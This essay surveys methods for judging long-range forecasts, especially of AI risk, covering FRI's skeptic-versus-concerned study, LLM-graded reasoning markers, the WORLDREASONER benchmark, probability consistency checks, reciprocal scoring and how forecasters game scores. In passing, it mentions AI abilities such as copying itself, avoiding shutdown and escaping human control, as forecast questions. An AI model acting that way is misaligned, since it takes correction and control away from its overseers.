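In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for indicators that might narrow the disagreement between two groups. In April and May 2023, it recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read, debated and looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100.

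The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said they changed their forecasts for reasons other than the project's arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Skeptics who distrusted theoretical arguments said a real demonstration would worry them more, and concerned participants said years of progress without such abilities would reassure them. Yet FRI expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between their forecasts, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair.

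Few questions mattered much to both groups. The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment research, and the skeptics about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Neither group expected to learn much about the risk of catastrophe from AI's near-term economic effects or from progress in many of its abilities.

The groups agreed about much of the long-term future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in most economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Results from 2030 can't settle a disagreement about what happens centuries later.

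An indicator can widen a disagreement while showing that one side forecast it better. Suppose a concerned forecaster gives a dangerous ability a 40% chance of appearing by 2030, and would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 20% to 32% if it appeared. A skeptic gives it a 5% chance and would go from 0.12% to 1.2%. If the ability appears, the evidence favors the concerned forecaster by eight to one on that question. The skeptic's estimate of catastrophe rises tenfold, but the gap between the two estimates grows from about 20 percentage points to 31.

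All these figures rely on people's predictions of how they would change their own minds. When the questions resolve in 2030, FRI can check whether the participants update as much as they said they would.

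## Can the reasoning behind a forecast be scored?

Long-range forecasts often come with written reasons, which people can grade years before the question resolves. The grades are useful only if forecasts with higher-graded reasoning tend to be more accurate. Researchers can check this on short-range questions, where they have both the reasons and the results.

### Sixty patterns of reasoning

In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied forecasts from a geopolitical tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Participants gave probabilities for political, economic and security events, and many explained their forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues kept each person's first explanation for each yes-or-no question and dropped any shorter than ten words. This left 55,463 explained forecasts on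 368 questions. The median explanation was 35 words long.

The researchers wrote descriptions of 60 reasoning patterns, which they call Explanation Quality Markers. They also predicted whether each pattern would go with better accuracy, worse accuracy or neither. "Statistical Reasoning", for example, means using past events or data to inform the forecast, and "Simplification Bias" means reducing a complex situation to a simplistic view. The scoring then went as follows:

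1. The language model GPT-4o read the question, its resolution rules, the forecaster's probability and the written reasons. It gave every pattern a 0 for no evidence, a 1 for partial or mixed evidence, or a 2 for clear evidence.
2. Karvetski and colleagues removed ten patterns that appeared in fewer than 1% of the explanations.
3. A statistical method called LASSO combined the remaining scores into one number. It gives each pattern a weight according to how much it helps predict accuracy, and sets the weight to zero if the pattern adds little.
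4. To avoid testing the weights on the data that produced them, the researchers calculated them on four fifths of the data and tested them on the remaining fifth. They repeated this until every fifth had served as the test.

A forecast's accuracy was its Brier score compared with that of the median of other people's latest forecasts, so nobody lost points for attempting a hard question. A forecaster's accuracy was their average performance relative to others over a season, among people who had explained their forecasts on at least ten questions.

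The combined score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.51 with the accuracy of forecasters. For older software, which mostly counts types of words, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.39. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation explained, so the combined score accounts for about 4% of the variation in accuracy among single forecasts and 26% among forecasters.

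The main reason for this difference is luck. A calibrated 10% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01 nine times out of ten and 0.81 once, even if the reasoning is equally good every time. Averaging over many questions removes much of this luck. Suppose skill explains 4% of the variation in the scores of single forecasts and independent luck explains the rest. Even a perfect measure of skill would then correlate with those scores at only 0.20. If each forecaster's score is an average over 30 questions, the correlation rises to about 0.75.

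The score for forecasters also covers the whole time a question was open, so it rewards people who kept their forecasts up to date, while the score for single forecasts covers only the first forecast. The 0.51 may therefore partly reflect how diligently forecasters updated.

### Which patterns went with accuracy

The pattern with the largest positive weight was "Forecast and Rationale Align", meaning that the probability fits the reasons given. For example, someone who argues that an event is very unlikely should give it a low probability. Mentioning how much time was left before the deadline was also associated with better accuracy, particularly among forecasters.

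The most harmful patterns in single forecasts were extreme confidence and confirmation bias, which here means citing evidence for a favored outcome without looking for evidence for others. Among forecasters, the most harmful patterns were oversimplifying, giving a probability that didn't match the reasons, and taking the "inside view", which means studying only the case at hand and ignoring similar past cases.

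The researchers correctly predicted the direction of most patterns with a clear correlation: 21 of 23 for single forecasts and 34 of 36 for forecasters. Unexpectedly, forecasters who complained that a situation was too complex to forecast were slightly more accurate than others.

Each weight measures only what a pattern adds after accounting for the others, so the weights would make poor writing tips. For example, calling an outcome inevitable or impossible has a positive weight, while extreme confidence has a negative one, although the two clearly overlap. Karvetski and colleagues also warn that their results are correlations, and that people may leave out their real reasons or invent reasons after choosing a number.

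The individual scores depend somewhat on the model and the instructions. When GPT-4o scored one pattern at a time instead of all 60 together, it gave the same score only about 60% of the time. The overall result is more robust, since Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced correlations of 0.15 and 0.54.

The markers are better at identifying weak reasoning than at ranking strong reasoning. Karvetski and colleagues sorted single forecasts into nine equal groups by their combined score. Average accuracy relative to other forecasts improved by 0.09 from the lowest group to the third-lowest, but by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. When comparing forecasters rather than single forecasts, accuracy kept improving further up the scale, though most of the improvement was again at the bottom.

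Where a forecaster has a track record, it is still a better guide to their future accuracy than the reasoning markers are. In a comparison across seasons, accuracy in one season had a correlation of 0.70 with accuracy in the next, compared with 0.55 for the markers. For single forecasts, the markers had a slightly higher correlation with accuracy than the track record did, 0.16 compared with 0.13. The markers also have the practical advantage that they can be used on someone's first forecast.

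### Human readers reward length

During the tournament's last season, forecasters rated the usefulness of other people's explanations from 1 to 5, using a checklist of good forecasting practice. Karvetski and colleagues compared these ratings with the markers, and later repeated the comparison in a new study with different questions and people. The table gives the correlations with accuracy:

| | Single forecasts, markers | Single forecasts, human ratings | Forecasters, markers | Forecasters, human ratings |
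|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| New study | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

The tournament's raters strongly favored long explanations. Their ratings correlated at 0.62 with the square root of the word count, which was almost unrelated to the accuracy of single forecasts. They gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, the strongest warning sign of a poor forecast. They also disagreed with one another. The average correlation between two raters' scores was only 0.33.

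The comparison wasn't entirely fair to the human raters in the tournament, who saw only the forecasters' reasons, while GPT-4o's input also included each forecaster's probability. The pattern with the largest positive weight was a probability that fit the reasons, which the human raters couldn't judge without seeing the probability.

The tournament's questions had resolved years before GPT-4o was trained, so its training data may have included the answers and led it to give lower scores to explanations that reached the wrong one. The new study used 24 questions that resolved in summer 2025, well after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. Karvetski and colleagues reused the tournament's weights unchanged, and the correlations fell only slightly from the original 0.19 and 0.51. Having the answers in the training data therefore can't explain most of the result.

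But the human ratings did slightly better than the markers on single forecasts in the new study. These raters scored how much each explanation helped them update their own forecasts, which may be easier to judge than how well it follows a checklist. They too preferred longer explanations. The markers therefore beat human readers fairly consistently at judging forecasters, but not at judging single forecasts.

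### Scoring outcome, evidence and reasoning separately

An AI system can answer a forecasting question correctly because it remembers the result or makes a lucky guess. Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026), in *WORLDREASONER*, tried to separate these cases from good forecasting. Their test has 345 questions that have already resolved. It gives an AI agent a simulated date, usually halfway between a question's opening and its resolution, and lets the agent search only articles from before that date. Each forecast gets separate scores for:

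- outcome, mainly whether the answer was correct
- evidence, the share of the agent's sources that also appear in a reference collection
- reasoning, the share of the five most important events in a reference diagram that also appear in the agent's own diagram of causes and effects, with similar wording and a date within seven days

Chi and colleagues tested six models on a subset of 120 questions. They excluded any question that had opened before a model's training data ended, and averaged the results:

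| What the agent did | Correct answers | Sources in the reference | Key events found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered from memory | 58.7% | – | – |
| Drew a diagram without searching | 56.6% | – | 4.9% |
| Searched | 68.8% | 62.9% | – |
| Searched and drew a diagram | 64.4% | 58.5% | 9.8% |
| Searched up to the day before resolution and drew a diagram | 74.7% | 68.4% | 14.4% |

Searching raised agents' accuracy by about ten percentage points. Agents that searched and drew a diagram found more of the key events than agents that only drew a diagram, but they got fewer answers right than agents that only searched. Chi and colleagues suggest that agents can find relevant events and still fail to turn them into a sensible probability.

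Among agents that searched and drew diagrams, 62.6% of the sources behind correct forecasts were in the reference collection, compared with 48.0% for incorrect ones. Correct forecasts also included slightly more of the key events (10.8% versus 8.0%). The link was much weaker for agents that only searched, with source figures of 63.7% and 61.5%. For one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, incorrect forecasts had the better sources.

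GPT-5.4 is the clearest case for judging forecasts by more than their outcomes. Without searching, it answered 69.2% of the 120 questions correctly, the best result among the six models. Its accuracy fell to 52.7% after Chi and colleagues removed the 65 questions that opened before its training data ended. It had answered about 83% of those 65 correctly. Some of them may have been easier, but memory is a likely explanation for much of the difference.

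### A reference that depends on the result

Chi and colleagues build their reference for good reasoning after a question resolves. An AI agent collects articles and writes an explanation of the outcome. A second agent converts this explanation into a diagram and estimates how strongly each event pushed toward or against that outcome.

Suppose a forecaster gives a company a 30% chance of releasing a new AI model by June. She thinks a chip shortage will probably delay it, but notes that a rival's launch might make the company hurry. The reference diagram will probably feature the shortage if the model comes out in July, and the rival's launch if it comes out in May. The same reasoning could therefore get different scores, which would bring outcome bias into a score that is supposed to be separate from the outcome.

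Correct forecasts may get higher reasoning scores partly because an agent that expects the actual result tends to cite articles that point toward it, and an explanation of that result tends to use the same articles. Some of the key events may also have happened after the simulated date. An agent could include those only by predicting them to within a week, so the reasoning score is partly another test of outcomes.

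The reference diagrams also contain errors. Human reviewers checked 492 events and accepted 68.3%. They rejected 23.0% for factual errors, such as a wrong date or a source that didn't support the event, and skipped the remaining 8.7%. They didn't check every causal link.

Chi and colleagues checked the diagrams against prices on a prediction market, and the overall direction matched on 75.3% of 81 questions. This match is weak support, because market prices tend to move toward the correct answer as a question nears resolution, and the agents that built the diagrams already knew the answer. Chi and colleagues say the reasoning scores measure agreement with hindsight, not whether the causal reasoning was valid.

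A fairer reference would use only articles published before the forecast date and be built by someone who doesn't know the result. The Explanation Quality Markers come closer to this. Their weights depend on past results, but a new explanation can be graded before anyone knows how its question will turn out.

### Do the probabilities fit together?

Some faults in a forecast can be found before the outcome is known. If a forecaster gives each of two candidates a 60% chance of winning the same election, the forecast is wrong whoever wins, because the probabilities add up to more than 100%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turned ten consistency rules like this one into automatic tests.

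Here is an invented set of AI timeline probabilities that breaks three of the rules. Each number might seem reasonable if someone asked about it separately:

| Statement | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI automates AI research by the end of 2028 | 40% |
| AGI arrives by the end of 2030 | 30% |
| AGI does not arrive by the end of 2030 | 60% |
| AGI arrives by the end of 2030, if AI automates AI research by the end of 2028 | 80% |
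| AGI arrives by the end of 2030, if AI doesn't automate AI research by then | 10% |
| Both the automation of AI research by 2028 and AGI by 2030 | 20% |

- **Negation.** An event and its opposite must add up to 100%, but 30% + 60% = 90%.
- **Conditional probability.** The chance of both events must be 40% × 80% = 32%, but the forecaster says 20%.
- **Expected evidence.** The overall chance of AGI must be the weighted average of the two cases, which is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 10% = 38%, but the forecaster says 30%.

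Paleka and colleagues measure how serious a violation is by the profit someone could make from it. In the simplest version, the forecaster sells a ticket that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2030 for 30 cents, and one that pays $1 if it doesn't for 60 cents. A buyer who takes both spends 90 cents and is certain to get $1 back. The actual measure imagines a market whose prices follow the log score. If p is the probability of an event and q is the probability of its opposite, the guaranteed profit is:

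−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This measure is zero when p and q add up to 100%. For 30% and 60% it is 0.011, just above the 0.01 threshold that Paleka and colleagues use for a failure. For 1% and 89%, which also add up to 90%, it is 0.057. The measure is therefore stricter near 0% and 100%, which suits forecasts of rare disasters.

The forecaster can repair the timeline in more than one way. She could keep the two conditional forecasts, raise the chance of AGI by 2030 to 38%, lower the chance of no AGI to 62%, and raise the chance of both events to 32%. Or she could keep the chance of AGI at 30% and of both events at 20%, change the conditional forecasts to 50% and about 17%, and set the chance of no AGI to 70%. Both sets pass all three checks, and she can't tell from logic alone which is closer to the truth.

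Paleka and colleagues tested whether more consistent language models forecast more accurately, using questions with known answers. On questions from forecasting platforms, models that broke the conditional-probability rule more badly also had worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92. On questions from news articles, the correlation was 0.71. Other checks were much less useful. For negation, the correlation was 0.60 on the platform questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where more consistent models tended to forecast worse.

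These figures come from a small set of models, and better models may simply be more consistent and more accurate. A forecaster can also be consistent without knowing anything, since answering 50% to every question passes the negation and expected-evidence checks perfectly.

Paleka and colleagues also adjusted a model's forecasts to make them consistent. The forecasts improved on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks or in accuracy. Training a model to forecast may improve its consistency more easily than enforcing consistency improves its accuracy. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a model on forecasting questions made its long-term predictions much more consistent.

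### Predicting another group's forecast

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that also works without an outcome. It divides skilled forecasters into separate groups and rewards each person for predicting the median forecast of another group. If you expect the other group to research the question carefully and have no reason to think it is biased, your best guess of its median is also your best guess of the truth.

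Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 with 1,284 people recruited online. They forecast ten quantities that would be known on June 30, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned the participants to three groups. In one, the five people whose forecasts were closest to the actual results would each win $100. In another, the prizes would go to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, five people chosen at random would win.

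The table shows the median error in each group, measured in standard deviations from the control group's average. Lower numbers are better:

| Group | Best guesses only | Whole range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for matching the results | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| The 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

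Reciprocal scoring worked as well as scoring against results when the researchers counted only people's best guesses, and slightly worse when they counted the whole range of each forecast, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The two groups with prizes for accuracy spent similar amounts of time on the questions, and both clearly beat the control group.

The experiment is weaker evidence for long-range forecasting than it seems. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that participants were predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, not of people with similar skill. They may have assumed that the superforecasters would be nearly right and so tried to predict the truth. The superforecasters were competing for prizes based on the actual results. On a question about 2100, neither group would have a result to aim for.

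In a second study, Karger and colleagues came closer to that situation. Two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how various government policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams' medians were fairly similar, but nobody can observe what would have happened under policies the government didn't adopt. As Lehmann notes, the study shows how to use the method but doesn't show that its answers are accurate.

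Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of rewarding honest answers that nobody can check, and concluded that the evidence for them is too sparse and weak to recommend them yet. But he describes a 2025 study by Atanasov and colleagues that is encouraging for forecasts of disaster. Scoring people against a combination of other people's forecasts improved their judgments of unlikely events about as much as Brier scoring did.

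### Can these methods judge forecasts of AI risk?

The weights behind the Explanation Quality Markers come from geopolitical questions that stayed open for weeks or months, so some of the patterns may matter less for AI risk. Mentioning the time left is useful when a deadline is a month away and little can change before then, but it is much less useful in a forecast about 2050. Penalizing the inside view makes sense only if there are similar past cases to consult, and people disagree about which cases, if any, resemble AGI.

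The markers also describe the form of an argument more than its truth. A forecaster might consider several scenarios, cite data and choose a probability that fits the reasons, and still rely on a false assumption about how fast computing power will grow. A grader has to know the subject to catch that mistake.

The markers are most useful for deciding which AI forecasts to ignore, because they identify weak reasoning better than they rank strong reasoning. They are unlikely to settle a dispute between two experts who have thought carefully. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, for instance, could both defend their opposing views on benchmark progress with data and without extreme confidence.

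Researchers could test the markers directly on forecasts about AI. Participants in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel wrote explanations of their 2025 forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems. A language model whose training data ended before the recent proofs could grade those explanations without knowing the results, and researchers could then compare the grades with the forecasts' accuracy. Repeating this for the panel's questions about 2030 would extend the test to several years, but many forecasts of AI risk cover decades.

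Consistency checks need the least adjustment, because the rules of probability are the same for next month and for 2100. Paleka and colleagues have already published 3,000 checks based on questions that resolve by 2028. The checks are also useful for forecasts that multiply the probabilities of several steps. Suppose someone gives AI a 50% chance of surpassing humans by 2100, a 20% chance of then escaping human control, and a 10% chance of then causing extinction. Multiplied together, these give a 1% chance of extinction by that path. If the same person puts the total risk of extinction from AI at 6%, they should explain where the other 5% comes from.

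But a forecast can pass every coherence check and still be far from the truth. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Each figure could belong to a coherent set of beliefs.

The same disagreement is a problem for reciprocal scoring, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends for questions like this because feedback on accuracy is slow. A forecaster who says 6% gets a perfect score if the experts are the reference group and a worse one if the superforecasters are. The method doesn't determine which group to use. Choosing the superforecasters for their record would mean relying on short-range outcomes again, and most of that record was not about AI.

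Groups that agree may share the same mistake. Both groups in that tournament thought AI was unlikely to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, with the experts at 8.6%. Suppose two other forecasters had said 5% and 60%, and were scored by squared distance from the experts' forecast. The first would have scored 0.001 and the second 0.26, where lower is better. Once AI had won gold, their Brier scores, where lower is also better, would have been 0.90 and 0.16.

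## What incentives does each way of judging create?

Forecasters who know how they will be judged may change how they work and what they say. Psychologists study this as "accountability", the expectation of having to answer to someone for a judgment. People answer only for whether they were right under outcome accountability, and only for how they reached their judgment under process accountability.

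### Experiments on accountability

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied accountability and political forecasting, told Beck (2017) that accountability almost always affects people's decisions, but not always for the better. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that accountability makes people think harder and more self-critically only under fairly narrow conditions. People need to know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain it. Their audience should be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask and not have revealed its own views. It also helps if the audience is interested in how they reached the judgment, not only in the result.

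*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) shows why these conditions matter. The researchers asked 325 people about four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants were anonymous, while others expected to defend their opinions to a person who was liberal, conservative or of unknown views. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers are more liberal, opinions averaged 4.8 among anonymous participants, 5.5 among those expecting a liberal and 4.4 among those expecting a conservative. Participants who didn't know the other person's views wrote the most complex thoughts, weighing several sides of an issue.

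All of these participants had written down their thoughts before giving an opinion. When other participants had to give their opinion first, expecting to defend it made their thoughts simpler and more one-sided. A forecaster who has already published a date for AGI is in a similar position to this second group.

Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) report in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* that process accountability worked better than outcome accountability in most laboratory studies that compared them. People who had to explain their process gave better-calibrated probabilities and were less likely to keep investing in a failing project. But in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found this advantage when each clue counted separately, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on the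 others.

Patil and colleagues also doubt that the laboratory results apply to real organizations. Laboratory participants usually didn't know which methods their judges preferred, so they had to think of a defense that would satisfy anyone. Employees often know the approved method and can follow it. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability*, a 2017 dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally didn't improve judgments on politically charged or highly random tasks, and sometimes made them worse.

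### A tournament that scored process and outcomes

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared the two systems in the last season of the geopolitical tournament that later supplied explanations for the Explanation Quality Markers. Between August 2014 and June 2015, 1,850 people could forecast up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. After giving everyone the same training, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three systems:

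- Outcome: participants received Brier scores and knew that only accuracy counted.
- Process: participants received a monthly score out of 100. Half came from other forecasters' ratings of their explanations. The other half came from how often they forecast each question, how many links they included, how many news stories they clicked on and how many explanations they wrote.
- Hybrid: accuracy and process counted equally.

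The table gives the Brier score of each group's average forecast, and how often reading an explanation led someone to change their own forecast. These Brier scores run from 0 to 2, so always answering 50% would score 0.5:

| Group | Brier score | Readings that changed a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The outcome group was the most accurate, and its lead over the process group grew during the season. Individual forecasters differed less. Those in the process group scored about 0.02 worse than those in the outcome group, and hybrid forecasters did about as well as outcome forecasters. A group with no accountability scored much worse (0.411), but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to it or trained them.

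The four counts in the process score had predicted accuracy in earlier seasons, and forecasters who reported using the recommended methods were more accurate in all three groups. Yet rewarding these habits didn't make the process group more accurate than the others. One possible reason is that people who click on many news stories out of curiosity learn more than people who click to earn points.

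The process group also saw how questions turned out, but outcome forecasters received new scores about three times a month and process forecasters only once, which may explain some of the difference. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a better process score might have produced better forecasts.

Process accountability did help readers, because process forecasters' explanations more often persuaded them to change their forecasts. When an explanation led someone to change a forecast, accuracy improved by about the same amount whichever group the writer belonged to.

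Outcome scoring suited the tournament because forecasters could learn from more than 130 questions in ten months. The experiment therefore supports scoring AI forecasts on many short-range questions, but it can't show that this would improve long-range forecasts.

### Winning a leaderboard by gambling

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty on average, but a prize for first place can reward gambling. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a single hidden coin toss that sets the chance of a yes on every question to either two-thirds or one-third. Nobody knows how the coin landed, so the honest forecast for every question is 50%.

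Suppose one forecaster gives that answer and two others each bet on one scenario. The table shows their expected log scores per question, where higher is better, and their chances of winning a contest with 100 questions:

| Forecast for every question | If yes is likelier | If no is likelier | Average score | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 | 48% |
| 33% | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 | 48% |
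| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 4% |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but almost never wins, because there is nearly always a gambler who guessed the scenario correctly. Against only one gambler, the honest forecaster would win 52% of the time.

Many AI forecasts might depend on the same unknown, such as whether a new training method works. If it does, many benchmark scores will rise together, and someone who was certain it would work will beat someone who allowed for both possibilities. When many forecasters hold different views about a shared cause, those who were overconfident in the right direction will tend to top the leaderboard, even if they weren't trying to game it. But some people do it on purpose. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted to choosing answers that maximized the chance of winning.

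They recommend testing forecasters over several periods that don't depend on the same events. With three independent periods of 100 questions, a gambler who picks a scenario each time has about an 18% chance of beating the honest forecaster, down from 48% with one period. Adding more questions about the same period wouldn't help, just as results from more states in one election can't replace results from more elections.

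Average Brier scores can also encourage forecasters to neglect rare events. Suppose a contest has 100 questions, half with a 50% chance of a yes and half with a 5% chance. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Someone who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate for the other questions scores 0.125. Someone who knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the other questions scores 0.099. A forecaster who wants to rank highly therefore gains more by working on the 50% questions, even if the rare events are disasters that matter far more.

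Organizations can manipulate outcome scores too. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe how managers at the food company H. J. Heinz changed the timing of shipments to make growth look steady, because their bonuses depended on rising earnings. They warn that managers of intelligence analysts could add easy questions or relabel errors as "almost right". Lewis (2020), in *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, finds that all the obvious measures of a track record can be gamed. Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, found signs that this happens in practice, with strategic incentives distorting professional forecasters' survey answers.

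### Passing a test without knowing anything

Economists have asked whether a test can expose a forecaster who knows nothing. The tester sees only forecasts and results, not the true probabilities. It seems reasonable to require that a real expert would almost certainly pass the test, whatever those probabilities are.

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that someone with no knowledge can produce forecasts that are likely to pass any such test, whatever happens. The proof treats forecasting as a game against nature. A forecaster who knew the probabilities nature was using would pass the test by announcing them. The minimax theorem then implies that, even without knowing them, the forecaster can choose forecasts partly at random in a way that is likely to pass whatever nature does.

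The theorem means that passing a test is weak evidence of knowledge if its designer made sure that no real expert would fail. Calibration tests have this weakness. The theorem doesn't mean that pundits know how to exploit it, or that their forecasts would be useful if they did.

*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that some tests avoid the problem, but they must use forecasts that depend on information nobody has yet, such as "if this model fails the benchmark in June, I'll give AGI by 2030 a 10% chance". Committing to such forecasts in advance gives forecasters less room to adapt as results arrive.

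A tester can also compare two experts. Al-Najjar and Weinstein prove in *Comparative testing of experts* that if one expert knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify that expert within a fixed time. An uninformed forecaster may pass a test alone but can't keep performing as well as an informed rival whose forecasts differ. This supports using likelihood ratios to compare forecasters, but the guarantee doesn't hold if neither is informed, which may well be the case for AGI forecasts.

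### Forecasters who care about their reputation

*Evaluating Strategic Forecasters* (Deb, Pai and Said, 2018) describes a politician who wants to hire a good election forecaster and can watch one make predictions before an election. The forecaster may be good or poor and will say whatever makes them look good. Both types learn more as the election approaches, but the good forecaster's information is more accurate.

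If the politician doesn't make the decision partly at random, the best rule is to choose a date in advance, ask for one prediction on that date, and hire the forecaster only if it comes true. To see why the date matters, suppose each piece of evidence points to the right answer 75% of the time for a good forecaster and 60% of the time for a poor one. Both predict whatever most of their evidence suggests:

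| Pieces of evidence | Good forecaster is right | Poor forecaster is right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 60% | 15 points |
| 7 | 93% | 71% | 22 points |
| 51 | Almost 100% | 93% | 7 points |

The best time to ask for a forecast is after seven pieces of evidence. The good forecaster has learned enough by then to stand out, but the poor one catches up as more evidence arrives. Similarly, predicting a benchmark score the week before its release shows little skill if the results have already started to leak.

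The politician gains nothing by rewarding consistent predictions. A good forecaster's evidence tends to be more consistent, so consistency would be informative if the politician could see that evidence. But the politician can't see it, and a poor forecaster can repeat the same prediction regardless of the evidence. Someone who has predicted AGI by 2030 for ten years therefore deserves no extra credit for never changing the date.

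Even under the best rule, chance has a large effect on how forecasters are judged. A correct prediction after seven pieces of evidence raises a 50% chance that the forecaster is good to only 57%. The result also applies only to predictions of a single yes-or-no event.

### Gaming a grade for reasoning

Forecasters can improve a reasoning score without improving their reasoning. The easiest way may be to write more, since human raters in the geopolitical tournament strongly favored long explanations. Forecasters who know that a grader looks for base rates and opposing arguments can also add a paragraph of each after choosing their probability, and a language model can write both in seconds. Chang and colleagues didn't tell participants exactly which habits they were counting, which made the score harder to game but also harder to learn from.

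Deference is harder to detect. The participants who moved their opinions toward those of a known audience did so after thinking about the issues, not simply by changing their answers at the last moment. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising professionals, found that accountability can encourage people to emphasize information their audience will accept over the most accurate information. Forecasters could likewise raise their estimates of extinction risk to seem reasonable to judges who are worried about AI, or lower them for judges who are skeptical.

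Tetlock and Mellers warn that process accountability, which judges analysts on how they reason, can lead colleagues to trade favors, and that analysts may put more effort into looking rigorous than into understanding the world. Reviewers who share an analyst's outlook may also miss the analyst's mistakes.

Organizers can prevent some of this by removing names from explanations, as Chang and colleagues did, and by choosing judges with opposing views and hiding their identities from forecasters. They can also check whether high grades still correlate with accuracy on short-range questions. If the correlation weakens after forecasters learn how the grading works, they are probably writing to please the graders.

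### Excuses for failed forecasts

The best argument against judging forecasts by their reasoning is that it lets people who keep being wrong stay trusted. A clever forecaster can nearly always explain why a failed forecast was sensible, and judges who share the forecaster's beliefs will tend to agree. If judges accept every such explanation, outcomes can't correct bad reasoning.

Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes how this happened among experts whose political forecasts he collected over about two decades. He had asked some of them in advance how much different outcomes would change their minds. Those whose forecasts failed then changed their minds less than their own earlier answers implied. He lists seven defenses they used. All of them can be legitimate:

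| Defense | Fair use | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions weren't met | The forecaster stated the conditions beforehand | The conditions appear only after the failure |
| An outside shock intervened | The shock broke the expected chain of events, and the forecast had allowed for surprises | Any unexpected event counts as a shock |
| It almost happened | Measurements show that the result was close | The only evidence is an imagined alternative history |
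| Right but early | The original forecast gave later dates a substantial probability | The deadline moves each time it passes |
| Politics is too unpredictable | The forecaster gave cautious probabilities from the start | The forecaster was confident until the failure |
| It was the right mistake | The forecaster said beforehand that they were exaggerating a risk to be safe | The forecaster presented the number as an honest estimate |
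| Something unlikely happened | This occurs about as often as the stated probabilities imply | This explains most of the forecaster's failures |

The last defense, bad luck, is the easiest to check. If a calibrated forecaster gives 80% to each of ten independent events, there is only about a 3% chance that five or more won't happen, so bad luck is a poor explanation for five failures.

A famous account of people excusing a failed prediction is now in doubt. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a small American group who expected a great flood in December 1954. It reports that when the flood didn't come, believers became more committed and began seeking converts. In 2025, Thomas Kelly used newly opened archives to argue that the group had sought converts before the failure and soon abandoned its beliefs. He also found that the researchers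 had interfered with the group. Tetlock's evidence about experts doesn't depend on this case, but the book can't be relied on as proof that failure usually strengthens belief.

### "Right but early" and "it almost happened"

To judge whether someone was right but early, we need the probabilities they gave to later dates. Suppose three forecasters predict an AI milestone, and it arrives in year 4:

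| Forecaster | Probability for years 1–2 | Probability for years 3–4 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 30% |
| Second | 90% | 5% |
| Skeptic | 10% | 15% |

The first two forecasters expected the milestone within two years, and both could claim to have been right but early. That claim is fair for the first, because the result favors that forecast over the skeptic's by two to one, but it is an evasion for the second, because the result favors the skeptic's forecast by three to one. Neither can claim to have been early before the milestone arrives, because it might never come.

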